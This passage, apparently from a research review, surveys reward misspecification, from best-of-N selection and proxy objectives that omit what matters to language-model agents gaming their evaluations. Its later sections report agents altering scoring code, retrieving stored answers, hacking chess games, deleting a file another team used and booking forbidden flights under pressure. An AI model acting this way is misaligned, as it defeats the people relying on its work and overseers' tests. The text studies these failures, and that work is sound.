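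The study's tasks are all simulated, its reward models are small, and most of its results average only 10 runs. The human labels cover two tasks and come from two people, the researchers themselves. The contrast between 0 out of 20 and 10 out of 10 is too large to be chance variation between runs, but those 20 runs all depend on one person's 300 labels, so another person's labels might give better or worse results.

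### Best-of-N selection since 2025

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N can get worse when N is too large. Ignoring constants and a logarithm, they bound its shortfall from a good comparison policy by

C/N + ε√N.

Here ε is the reward model's typical error on the base policy's responses, and C grows as the comparison policy puts more probability on responses that the base policy rarely produces. If C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 with 100 candidates and 1.0 with 10,000. Adding candidates raises the chance that a good response is available, but also the chance that a wrongly scored one is selected.

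Their remedy uses the same chi-squared weights as Bakshi and Bose's rule. Because a separate setting limits the search, drawing more candidates does not weaken the guarantee. On school mathematics problems, choosing the best of 8,192 answers with a weak reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the chi-squared method raised it by 12.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the chi-squared method, because Huang and colleagues chose its best setting but did not tune N.

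Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by win rate, the chance that the selected response beats one from the base model. By this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal if the reward model ranks typical pairs accurately, and the chi-squared method can do much worse. A large N can still cause harm, so they propose a rule that penalises making any response more than a set number of times as likely as it was under the base model. Their result is consistent with Bakshi and Bose's theorem, which concerns average return. A designer who cares how bad the failures are should prefer average return, because the win rate counts a narrow loss and a terrible one the same.

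Several researchers have tried to predict when best-of-N will fail. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use a method that needs no labels. They estimate how the highest scores are distributed for each prompt and select more cautiously when many responses score close to the maximum. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, argue that the scores alone are not enough and that someone must check whether the top-scoring responses are good. With 64 candidates, half of the selected responses come from roughly the top 1% of scores, a region that hardly affects an average measure of quality.

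Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 responses to each prompt. The top-scoring responses were worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. In those cases, limiting N raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and a softer selection rule did equally well.

In the same experiments, ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as checking the top scores at predicting where a limit would help. This seems to conflict with the drawer results, but Gui and colleagues measured accuracy on the same pool of responses from which best-of-N chose, while Bakshi and Bose's held-out pairs came from different behaviour than the planner's proposals. The two studies suggest that ranking accuracy can be a useful warning if designers measure it on the candidates the agent will compare.

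More labels also help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They argue that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, 500 times as many comparisons would increase the gain by only about 40%. They also conclude that designers should let the KL divergence grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

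Best-of-N also carries risks for robots that choose among candidate actions. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) added errors to the simulator that scored a robot's candidate actions. Across 60 cases, increasing the candidates from 1 to 75 still raised safe task completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulator. But in one group of tasks near simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose this group after seeing the results, so it shows that harm can occur but not how often.

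They also tested a rule that discarded every action the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75, the number of unsafe actions that passed this filter and were selected rose from 95 to 161. Selecting actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen, raised safe completion by about 4 percentage points for two of the three types of error.

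An overall success rate can hide this kind of damage. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robots against rewards learned from images and found cases in which the robots completed more tasks but also acted on the wrong object more often.

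## Objectives that leave out part of what matters

The delivery robot broke parcels because its measure left out damage. An omission like this does the most harm when the missing item competes for resources with something the measure counts, because the planner can then raise its score by shifting resources away from the missing item.

### How a planner spends what its measure omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model the world as a list of attributes that a person values. Raising any attribute increases the person's utility but uses limited resources. Once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy.

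If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase one the proxy includes, and score higher.

Suppose a delivery company has 10 hours of staff time a day to divide between speeding up deliveries and packing parcels carefully. With a hours on speed and b hours on packing, its true utility is

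U = 10 − 2<sup>5−a</sup> − 2<sup>5−b</sup>.

The company loses 2<sup>5−a</sup> from late parcels and 2<sup>5−b</sup> from broken ones, so each extra hour halves the loss it addresses.

| Hours on speed | Hours on packing | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 7 | 3 | 5.75 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 1 | −6.1 |
| 10 | 0 | −22 |

The company starts with 3 hours on speed and tells a planner to maximise speed, so the planner's score rises with every hour it moves from packing to speed. Moving the first two hours raises true utility from 5.75 to 8, because late parcels were the bigger problem. Moving two more undoes the gain, and moving the last three lowers true utility to −22.

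True utility falls because each extra hour on speed adds less than the one before, while each hour taken from packing subtracts more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources this uses. If utility were 2a + b instead, the sensitivities would be constant, and every hour moved to speed would raise utility by 1. With the original utility, if a contract set a floor of 4 hours for packing, the planner would stop at 6 hours on speed, where true utility is 7.5, and the company would be better off than at the start.

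Their main theorem covers any number of attributes. It requires that, for every level of utility, the possible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. When this holds, for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, fully optimising the proxy leaves utility below that level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Given some technical conditions, sensitivities that fall towards zero are enough to meet the requirement. A designer cannot learn from the theorem how low the floors are in practice.

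Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best state sets each to 5, for a total of 20. If the system maximises only revenue plus engagement quality and the other two fall to zero, those two reach about 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, true utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy counted.

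### More capable agents with lower true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents do worse on the true objective. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained neural networks of different sizes on these proxies. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those cases the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

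In one traffic task, self-driving cars joined a busy highway. The true objective was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the merging cars on the ramp, so the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did the average commute time, because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

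The pandemic proxy counted public health and the economy but omitted political consequences. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it also imposed strict rules when the public could see little sign of infection. In the insulin task, the proxy counted health risk but not money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. An emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin costs $0.32, so preventing a visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. The larger network's treatment was more expensive overall, though a patient who can easily afford insulin might still prefer it.

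The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the tasks, so checking the correlation would have given a designer little warning. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. They tested several detectors on five tasks. Given one problematic and one acceptable policy, every detector they report identified the problematic one less than 60% of the time on at least one task.

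These results don't show how often capability backfires in general, because Pan and colleagues wrote the proxies to be faulty. Capability also helped in some cases. In Riverraid, larger networks flew more skilfully and generally scored better on both the proxy and the true objective.

### When to stop optimising

If true reward rises before it falls, an agent could stop near the peak. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this pattern in small Markov decision processes with randomly generated true and proxy rewards. As they increased the optimisation pressure, true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Real proxies are not random, so the effect may be more or less common in practice.

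They explain this geometrically, describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. The possible policies then fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. The further a policy lies in that direction, the higher its reward. An agent that increases its proxy as steeply as possible moves straight in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then slides along the face. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, moving straight raises both, but sliding along a face can then lower the true reward.

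This leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward is at most an angle θ from the proxy, and the agent is moving at an angle φ to the proxy. The true reward could then be as much as φ + θ away from the agent's direction of travel. If this sum exceeds 90°, true reward might be falling, so the agent should stop when

cos φ < sin θ.

If the proxy's direction has length 1, the agent can measure cos φ as the proxy reward it gains per unit of distance. When θ is 30°, the agent stops once this gain drops below 0.5. It keeps sliding along a face at 50° to the proxy, where the gain is 0.64, but not along one at 70°, where the gain is 0.34.

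The rule prevented a fall in true reward in every experiment, but stopping early also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because the agent stops as soon as any possible true reward within θ of the proxy might fall, even if most would keep rising. Karwowski and colleagues also note that the guarantee fails if θ is too small. A designer who doesn't know what the proxy omits will find it hard to choose θ.

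### Agents that partly share the designer's objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot cares only about its proxy. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider an agent that partly shares the designer's objective. It has a fixed amount of effort to divide among several aspects of quality. If aspect i has true weight w<sub>i</sub> and the evaluation rewards it with weight r<sub>i</sub>, the agent gives it weight

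λr<sub>i</sub> + (1 − λ)w<sub>i</sub>,

where λ is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent. For an aspect that the evaluation omits, only (1 − λ)w<sub>i</sub> remains.

Suppose two aspects matter equally, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one, with r<sub>i</sub> = w<sub>i</sub>. If λ is ½, the agent gives the omitted aspect half the weight of the measured one. It then spends 80% of its effort on the measured aspect and 20% on the omitted one, so it neglects the omitted aspect but does not drive it to its floor. Total quality is about 5% lower than with an even split, which would be best.

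Wang and Huang argue that the problem gets worse when agents use many tools, because quality depends on how each pair of tools works together. If every tool and every pair needs its own check, 10 tools need 55 checks and 100 tools need 5,050. Evaluators who can run five checks per tool would complete 91% of the checks needed for 10 tools, but 10% of those needed for 100. This assumes that each check covers only one tool or pair, whereas a single test of the finished work might catch faults in many combinations.

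Wang and Huang's model does not support their further conclusion that the harm grows without bound as coverage falls. With many equally important aspects and the other settings from the example, the loss peaks at about 6% when the evaluation covers a third of the aspects. As coverage falls further, the loss shrinks towards zero, because almost every aspect has the same reduced weight and the agent divides its effort nearly as the designer would.

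### How much information a safe objective needs

A designer could try to prevent omissions by specifying more. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy would need before a very capable agent could safely maximise it. They consider consequentialist rewards, which depend only on the outcome, so their argument does not cover an agent rewarded for imitating people's actions.

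Information here means the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the true reward is equally likely to be any of eight functions and the proxy identifies it exactly, the mutual information is 3 bits. If the proxy is chosen at random, the mutual information is zero. A designer who builds the proxy from k bits of data, such as a file of people's choices, cannot get more than k bits of mutual information.

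An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that fully understands its environment could achieve it. Marklund and colleagues average this probability over the environments the agent might face.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without information about the environment or the true reward. The primordial value is the best expected true reward from an agent that understands its environment but maximises a reward function unrelated to the true one. An untrained robot, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. The contemporary value can therefore be much higher than the primordial value, and performance is called catastrophic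 if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

Let T be this threshold, V the primordial value, σ the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case, and p the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If the agent's expected true reward is at least T, they prove that

mutual information ≥ (1/p) × D(T ‖ V + σ/2).

Here D(x ‖ y) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities x and y:

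D(x ‖ y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

### Why the bound holds in a simple case

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a simple case in which every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Suppose each outcome independently has a 1% chance of being safe and a 0.1% chance of being attainable. An uninformed policy is safe 95% of the time, and the designer wants the agent to be safe at least 90% of the time.

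One can picture the outcomes sorted at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which the environment then makes attainable. The agent picks the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. Because the designer fixed the proxy without knowing which group would be attainable, a safe outcome must have the highest proxy score in nearly all of them.

If the proxy contains no information, the top outcome in a group is safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 90% takes at least D(0.9 ‖ 0.01) ≈ 5.5 bits of information. Information about one group doesn't help with another, so the 1,000 groups together need about 5,500 bits. Making some groups safer than others does not reduce the total, because D is convex. The general theorem, with its extra σ/2, gives a lower figure, about 3,200 bits.

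Each figure is less than a page of text, but Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be prohibitive in practice. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent that manages an energy grid might take terabytes. Any particular outcome is very unlikely to be attainable, so they think the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

That estimate seems too high. By the paper's own analysis, the D term reflects the information needed to find some safe outcome, not to describe one in full. If 1% of outcomes are safe, finding one takes about 7 bits, however long its description. With an attainability of one in a billion, the bound in the simple case would be about 700 megabytes, much less than a large language model's training text. The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or attainability is far lower.

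### Goldilocks' Law

A proxy with too little information to be safe under full optimisation can still be useful if the agent optimises it gently. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. Their limited agent starts by giving equal probability to the policies that look best without any information. It then multiplies each policy's probability by e<sup>λs</sup>, where s is the policy's proxy score and λ is now the optimisation pressure, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

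Suppose there are three kinds of policy:

| Kind of policy | Initial share | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49.95% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Fair | 49.95% | 0 | 0.4 |
| Disastrous | 0.1% | 3 | −1 |

The proxy ranks good policies above fair ones but gives its highest score to the disastrous ones.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of a disastrous policy | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
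| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 9% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 43% | −0.10 |
| Full optimisation | 100% | −1 |

A little optimisation helps because it mostly moves probability from fair policies to good ones. At λ = 0, true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the proxy scores and the true values, so slight optimisation helps whenever that covariance is positive. Marklund and colleagues construct a suitable proxy by adding a scaled-down copy of the true reward to random noise. By scaling the copy down further, they can make the proxy carry as little information about the true reward as they like, while the covariance stays positive on average.

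The theorem shows only that some proxy of this kind exists if the uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. A proxy that misranks ordinary policies can do harm from the start, as Bakshi and Bose found on the drawer task with 500 labels. The theorem also doesn't specify which value of λ to use.

### What the information bound assumes

The theorem treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, so an agent that knows a flood is bad learns nothing about a slightly deeper flood. To partly address this, Marklund and colleagues divide the outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent between cells. The bound has the same form but uses the attainability of a whole cell, meaning the chance that the agent can reach any outcome in it.

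They argue that this may change little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. In the extreme case, all the outcomes in a cell are attainable in exactly the same environments, so the cell is no more attainable than any one of them. But if a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, each independently attainable one time in 1,000, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time. With cells like this, the bound in the simple case falls from 5,500 bits to about 9. The argument therefore depends heavily on how attainability varies among outcomes that people value equally.

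An outcome that the agent can almost always reach also weakens the bound. For instance, an agent can usually switch itself off and leave everything else alone. In the energy-grid example, an agent that does nothing leaves the provider with the current value. If all such outcomes share a cell, the theorem no longer rules out a short, safe objective that rewards inaction, though the resulting agent would be useless.

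The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of what is attainable. People form many of their preferences around things they have experienced or could obtain, so the two are probably related. Feedback about familiar outcomes may then be more informative about attainable ones than the theorem implies.

The agent in the theorem knows its environment completely and finds the exact policy that maximises its proxy. Real agents do neither, and Goldilocks' Law shows that such limits can protect against harm. The theorem therefore doesn't identify how capable an agent must be to become dangerous. Marklund and colleagues also leave open whether the theorem applies to systems that stop learning after training, since these need not explicitly maximise anything when people use them.

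The assumption that the objective stays fixed is the easiest one for a designer to change. In the simple case, the proxy needs 5,500 bits only because the designer does not know which of the 1,000 groups will be attainable. A designer who could wait to find out would need to provide only 5.5 bits.

### Correcting the objective during use

Economists have long studied a similar problem with contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which cannot cover every situation. People often sign an incomplete contract and plan to renegotiate it when they know more.

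Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating a proxy can work, as in the delivery company example. The sensitivity of speed is initially 16 times that of packing, so speed is the right thing to count at first. Once the planner has moved two hours, the sensitivities are equal and the company should stop it. The company will do so at the best point if it checks after each hour moved, but it will have gained nothing if it waits until four hours have been moved.

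The guarantee requires the robot to change the world slowly compared with how often the person checks. The robot must also not waste resources, for example by cutting packing without gaining any speed. If it might waste them, only switching it off at once is safe in the worst case. The robot must not prevent the person from changing the proxy, and the person must notice when omitted attributes start to matter.

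Another remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a true gain. This would be safe but pointless for the delivery company, because all 10 hours are already in use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get the best result by combining the two remedies. At each check, the person lets the robot trade only between the most and least sensitive attributes and holds the rest constant. Under their assumptions, the robot eventually reaches the best possible state.

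An agent can also be uncertain about its objective. In inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the agent treats the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It considers which true objectives would have led the designer to write that reward for the situations they had in mind. If the robot's owner had only smooth floors in mind, the robot can't tell from a reward for speed whether the owner cares about rough ground.

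Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the cobbles being harmless and to their doing damage as bad as a 10-minute delay. The 9-minute yard route is then equivalent to an average of 9 + 0.5 × 10 = 14 minutes, so the robot takes the 11-minute corridor, as it would for any chance of damage above 20%. Asking the owner first would save 1 minute on average, not counting the time spent asking.

This protection depends on the robot considering the right possibilities. If its description of the world doesn't distinguish cobbles from smooth floors, it cannot account for the possibility that cobbles matter. As Pan and colleagues report, the 2017 experiments used a 10-by-10 navigation grid, where listing the possibilities is much easier than in an open world.

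The agent can ask better questions if it considers why the designer might have made a mistake. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) attributes some misspecification to users' false beliefs about what the agent can do. An owner who thinks the robot cannot enter the yard, for example, has no reason to mention cobbles. The method uses possible misunderstandings like this to choose its questions.

Learning from people's choices can introduce new errors, because people choose some things only as a means to something else. An earlier paper, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. An assistant might conclude that she likes vegetables, when she actually dislikes them and eats them for her health.

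An environment with three states shows how much damage such an objective can do. In the common state, the agent gets no reward and has a small chance of leaving at each step. When it leaves, it enters an intermediate state, where it loses 1 per step and can move to a goal worth M. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state. If the chance of leaving is 1% and M is 100, an agent that always moves from the intermediate state to the goal earns about 0.97 per step.

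Now suppose the proxy gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, because people value it as a way to reach the goal. Under the proxy, staying there earns 5 per step and moving on earns about 1, so the agent stays. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard method of learning from choices can produce this error even with unlimited data. Many tasks will be less sensitive to the error, because the example requires a goal the agent can rarely reach and an intermediate state where it can stay indefinitely.

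Developers can make later corrections easier by keeping predictions separate from preferences. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* argues that if the objective may change, developers should train a system to predict accurately and apply preferences afterwards. Building preferences into training can discard information that a later objective would need. But if people find the predictions too difficult to use well, building in the preferences can still be better.

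### The case for a general limit on optimisation

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that correction is not enough and that developers need a general limit on how hard they optimise general-purpose AI systems. They point out that training never fully achieves its stated objective, because the model cannot represent every possible behaviour, the data are finite, and training stops before finding the best solution. They add that the stated objective never fully captures what the developer wants.

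Maier and colleagues then draw on work by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, and by Majka and El-Mhamdi, which showed that the effect of strong optimisation depends on how common extreme discrepancies between the proxy and the goal are, compared with extreme values of the goal. Nobody can write down the full goal of a general-purpose system, so nobody can measure the discrepancy or locate in advance the point where optimisation becomes harmful. Maier and colleagues also expect capable agents to resist correction, because being corrected would lower their scores, so a developer who passes the harmful point might be unable to go back. They propose stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model.

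This argument covers more cases than the information bound, which applies only to fixed consequentialist objectives, but its support is weaker. Marklund and colleagues prove their result from stated conditions, whereas Maier and colleagues treat the harmful case as a plausible default. They argue that a proxy for a complex goal leaves many dimensions unconstrained, so the discrepancy has many ways to grow. But having many sources of error does not by itself make extreme errors common, because the sum of many small, independent errors tends towards a bell curve. Extreme errors become common if some dimensions can go very badly wrong or if many go wrong together, which has to be checked for each system.

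Their first premise also partly undermines their conclusion, because a model that fails to maximise its stated objective is already limited in a sense. And setting a safety margin requires estimating the point that they think nobody can locate. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues also requires an estimate, but the designer knows exactly what to estimate, namely θ. Developers may also detect the harmful point as they approach it, as Bakshi and Bose did for robot planners with 100 ranked pairs of plans. The case for a limit set in advance is therefore strongest for systems whose mistakes people could not reverse.

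## Language-model agents scored by imperfect measures

A language model can work as an agent when software lets it run commands, read the results and choose its next step. It writes its plans as text. A programmer who asks such an agent to build a database wants one that works, but usually judges it with a test suite, a collection of small automatic checks. The share of tests passed is the proxy. For other tasks, the proxy may be a numerical score or the verdict of a human or model grader. Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising the score in a way the designer did not intend.

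### Optimising the score in training and during a task

Developers often train language-model agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour in its high-scoring attempts more likely. If tampering with a test sometimes earns a high score, training can make the model tamper more often.

The score can also affect the result later, while the agent works on a task. An agent that can run the tests will revise its code until they pass, and an outer program may keep the highest-scoring of several attempts, a form of best-of-N selection.

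*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, points out that a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation, so gaming one suggests a habit learned in training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that such habits carry over to new tasks. After training in an environment that allowed gaming, three small models attempted programming problems from a different collection. Of their answers that passed the visible tests, 10% to 14% involved cheating.

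### Gridworlds turned into text

The AI Safety Gridworlds (2017) are small maps with two scores. The agent's observed reward is the proxy, and a hidden reward measures what the designer wants. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these maps into text tasks for language models.

In the task Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track. It receives the observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can also collect reward by stepping back and forth over one tile.

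Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. Before training, all of them scored near the bottom on both the observed and the hidden reward. After training, the two largest earned an observed reward of about 22 in Boat Race, but their hidden reward was near 0. A larger model that completed laps without this training earned an observed reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48. Going round the track therefore earned barely more observed reward than stepping back and forth.

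Training can reinforce only behavior that a model tries. These models found the back-and-forth loop at once and never tried a full lap. In a similar task, a shortcut crossed a forbidden square, and the observed reward included the penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor was present. Prompting the model to explore delayed the habit of taking the shortcut but did not prevent it. Giving the model a longer record of its moves did not help either.

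### How often agents game realistic tasks

METR tested o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, on software and AI research tasks. It found that the model gamed the scoring in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, gaming was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of about 30%. In some runs the model altered the scoring code, and in others it retrieved an answer stored for checking. Gaming may have been more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function there, but those tasks may also have been harder.

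After one such run, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, METR added instructions not to cheat, but the model still planned to do so in most runs.

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers newer models. It reports how often 20 models cheated while doing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

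| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order among the best models is uncertain. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

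These rates include crossing boundaries as well as fooling a score, because Gray Swan counts both as cheating. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

A model's rate of exploiting shortcuts in one setting is also a poor guide to its rate in another. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in text games so that a program could record every use. GPT-5.4 never opened a file containing the answer, but it exploited a planted bug in 28% of its trajectories, each a series of three games. GLM-5.1 opened the answer file in 10% and read its opponent's private instructions in 60%.

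### Whether more capable models game more

In Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues' *SpecBench* (2026), agents write programs that range from a small data parser to an operating system. The agents can see tests of individual features, while hidden tests check whether those features work together as the written specification requires. A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 38 percentage points.

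All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but models with higher scores on a general knowledge exam passed more of the hidden ones. The gap between their visible and hidden scores was therefore smaller, though even the strongest models had one. Gaps were also larger for longer programs. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program length.

The gap is a good measure of how far the visible tests overstate quality, but it does not identify the cause. Zhao and colleagues treat all of it as reward hacking, and some cases were clearly gaming, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. However, an honest programmer with limited skill could also write features that work separately and fail together.

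Other evidence suggests the opposite. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 Palisade Research experiment in which models had to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat fairly. The earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack the game in 36% of its runs, while o3 hacked it in 88%.

Task difficulty may explain part of this conflict. Roth and colleagues made three games harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in a word game, and most of the five models they tested used the planted shortcuts more often as difficulty rose. A stronger model has less need for a shortcut on a given task, but it may be better at finding one, and people are likely to give it harder tasks. Difficulty can also reduce gaming if it makes the shortcut harder to use, which is how *Countdown-Code* explains why its models cheated less on harder programming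 problems.

Comparisons between successive models also conflict. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs on Gray Swan's tests, compared with 4.1% for Opus 5.5. But *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. It tested the model on simulated cybersecurity tasks, while Gray Swan tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on ordinary work.

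AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear relationship between capability and cheating on its cybersecurity tasks, although every model tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time. AISI concludes that the details of training matter a great deal. That conclusion fits the evidence better than a general rule that stronger models cheat more, or that they cheat less.

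### More reasoning and more search

Comparing different models cannot isolate the effect of reasoning effort, because the models also differ in training. Çağatan and Zhao therefore also varied the effort of a single model, GPT-5-mini, on Boat Race. Its hidden reward rose from 12.7 at medium effort to 21.2 at high effort. When Qwen3-235B-Instruct was allowed a longer answer, its hidden reward fell slightly, from −9.1 to −10.2.

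The version of Qwen3 trained to reason at length, called Thinking, did much better on Boat Race but not on every task.

| Task | Instruct: observed | Instruct: hidden | Thinking: observed | Thinking: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete laps of a track | −19.9 | −9.1 | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Avoid a forbidden shortcut | 22.5 | 5.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Water tomatoes | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Push a box without getting it stuck | 42.4 | 34.1 | 32.3 | 22.8 |

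In the tomato task, an agent can make dry plants look watered. The Thinking version earned more observed reward but less hidden reward on this task, as one would expect if it were gaming the observed reward. In the box task, it did worse on both measures.

More search did not reliably remove the gap in *SpecBench*. Typical gaps remained throughout the search, and the worst often grew. The effect of the search method varied by agent. For the coding agent Codex, the largest gap came from refining one program step by step and keeping the version with the best visible score. For another agent, OpenCode, this method did better than a tree search that explored several branches.

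### Three causes that look alike

A flawed score is the clearest explanation for the trained models' behavior in Boat Race. They earned almost as much observed reward as a model that completed laps, so training put little pressure on them to change. A better measure would have shown the difference in behavior. Evaluations can have a similar flaw when agents can find the answers. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information that would not be available in the realistic setting.

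Poor planning can produce the same behaviour. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini also stepped back and forth over one arrow tile, but its observed reward was only 9.4, less than half the reward for completing laps, so it was failing on the proxy as well as on the true objective. Çağatan and Zhao had not told the models the goal, which made planning harder. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0.

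Misreading the map caused other failures. On an island map where the observed and hidden rewards were identical, most of the smaller trained models walked into the water because they mistook it for the goal. Misreading can also look like good behaviour: Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well on a test of whether agents accept being switched off, but only because it mistook the switch-off tile for an object to collect.

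Agents may also break rules they understand because the rules block their goal. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) created such conflicts in travel planning, web use, tool use and a medical setting. In one case, a traveller had to reach Tokyo by 09:00, the rules forbade flying, and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. The right response was to explain that no permitted plan existed. The agent refused to book a flight when there was no urgency, but under pressure it booked one as an "exception".

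| Model | Constraints met, low pressure | Constraints met, high pressure | Goals achieved, low pressure | Goals achieved, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
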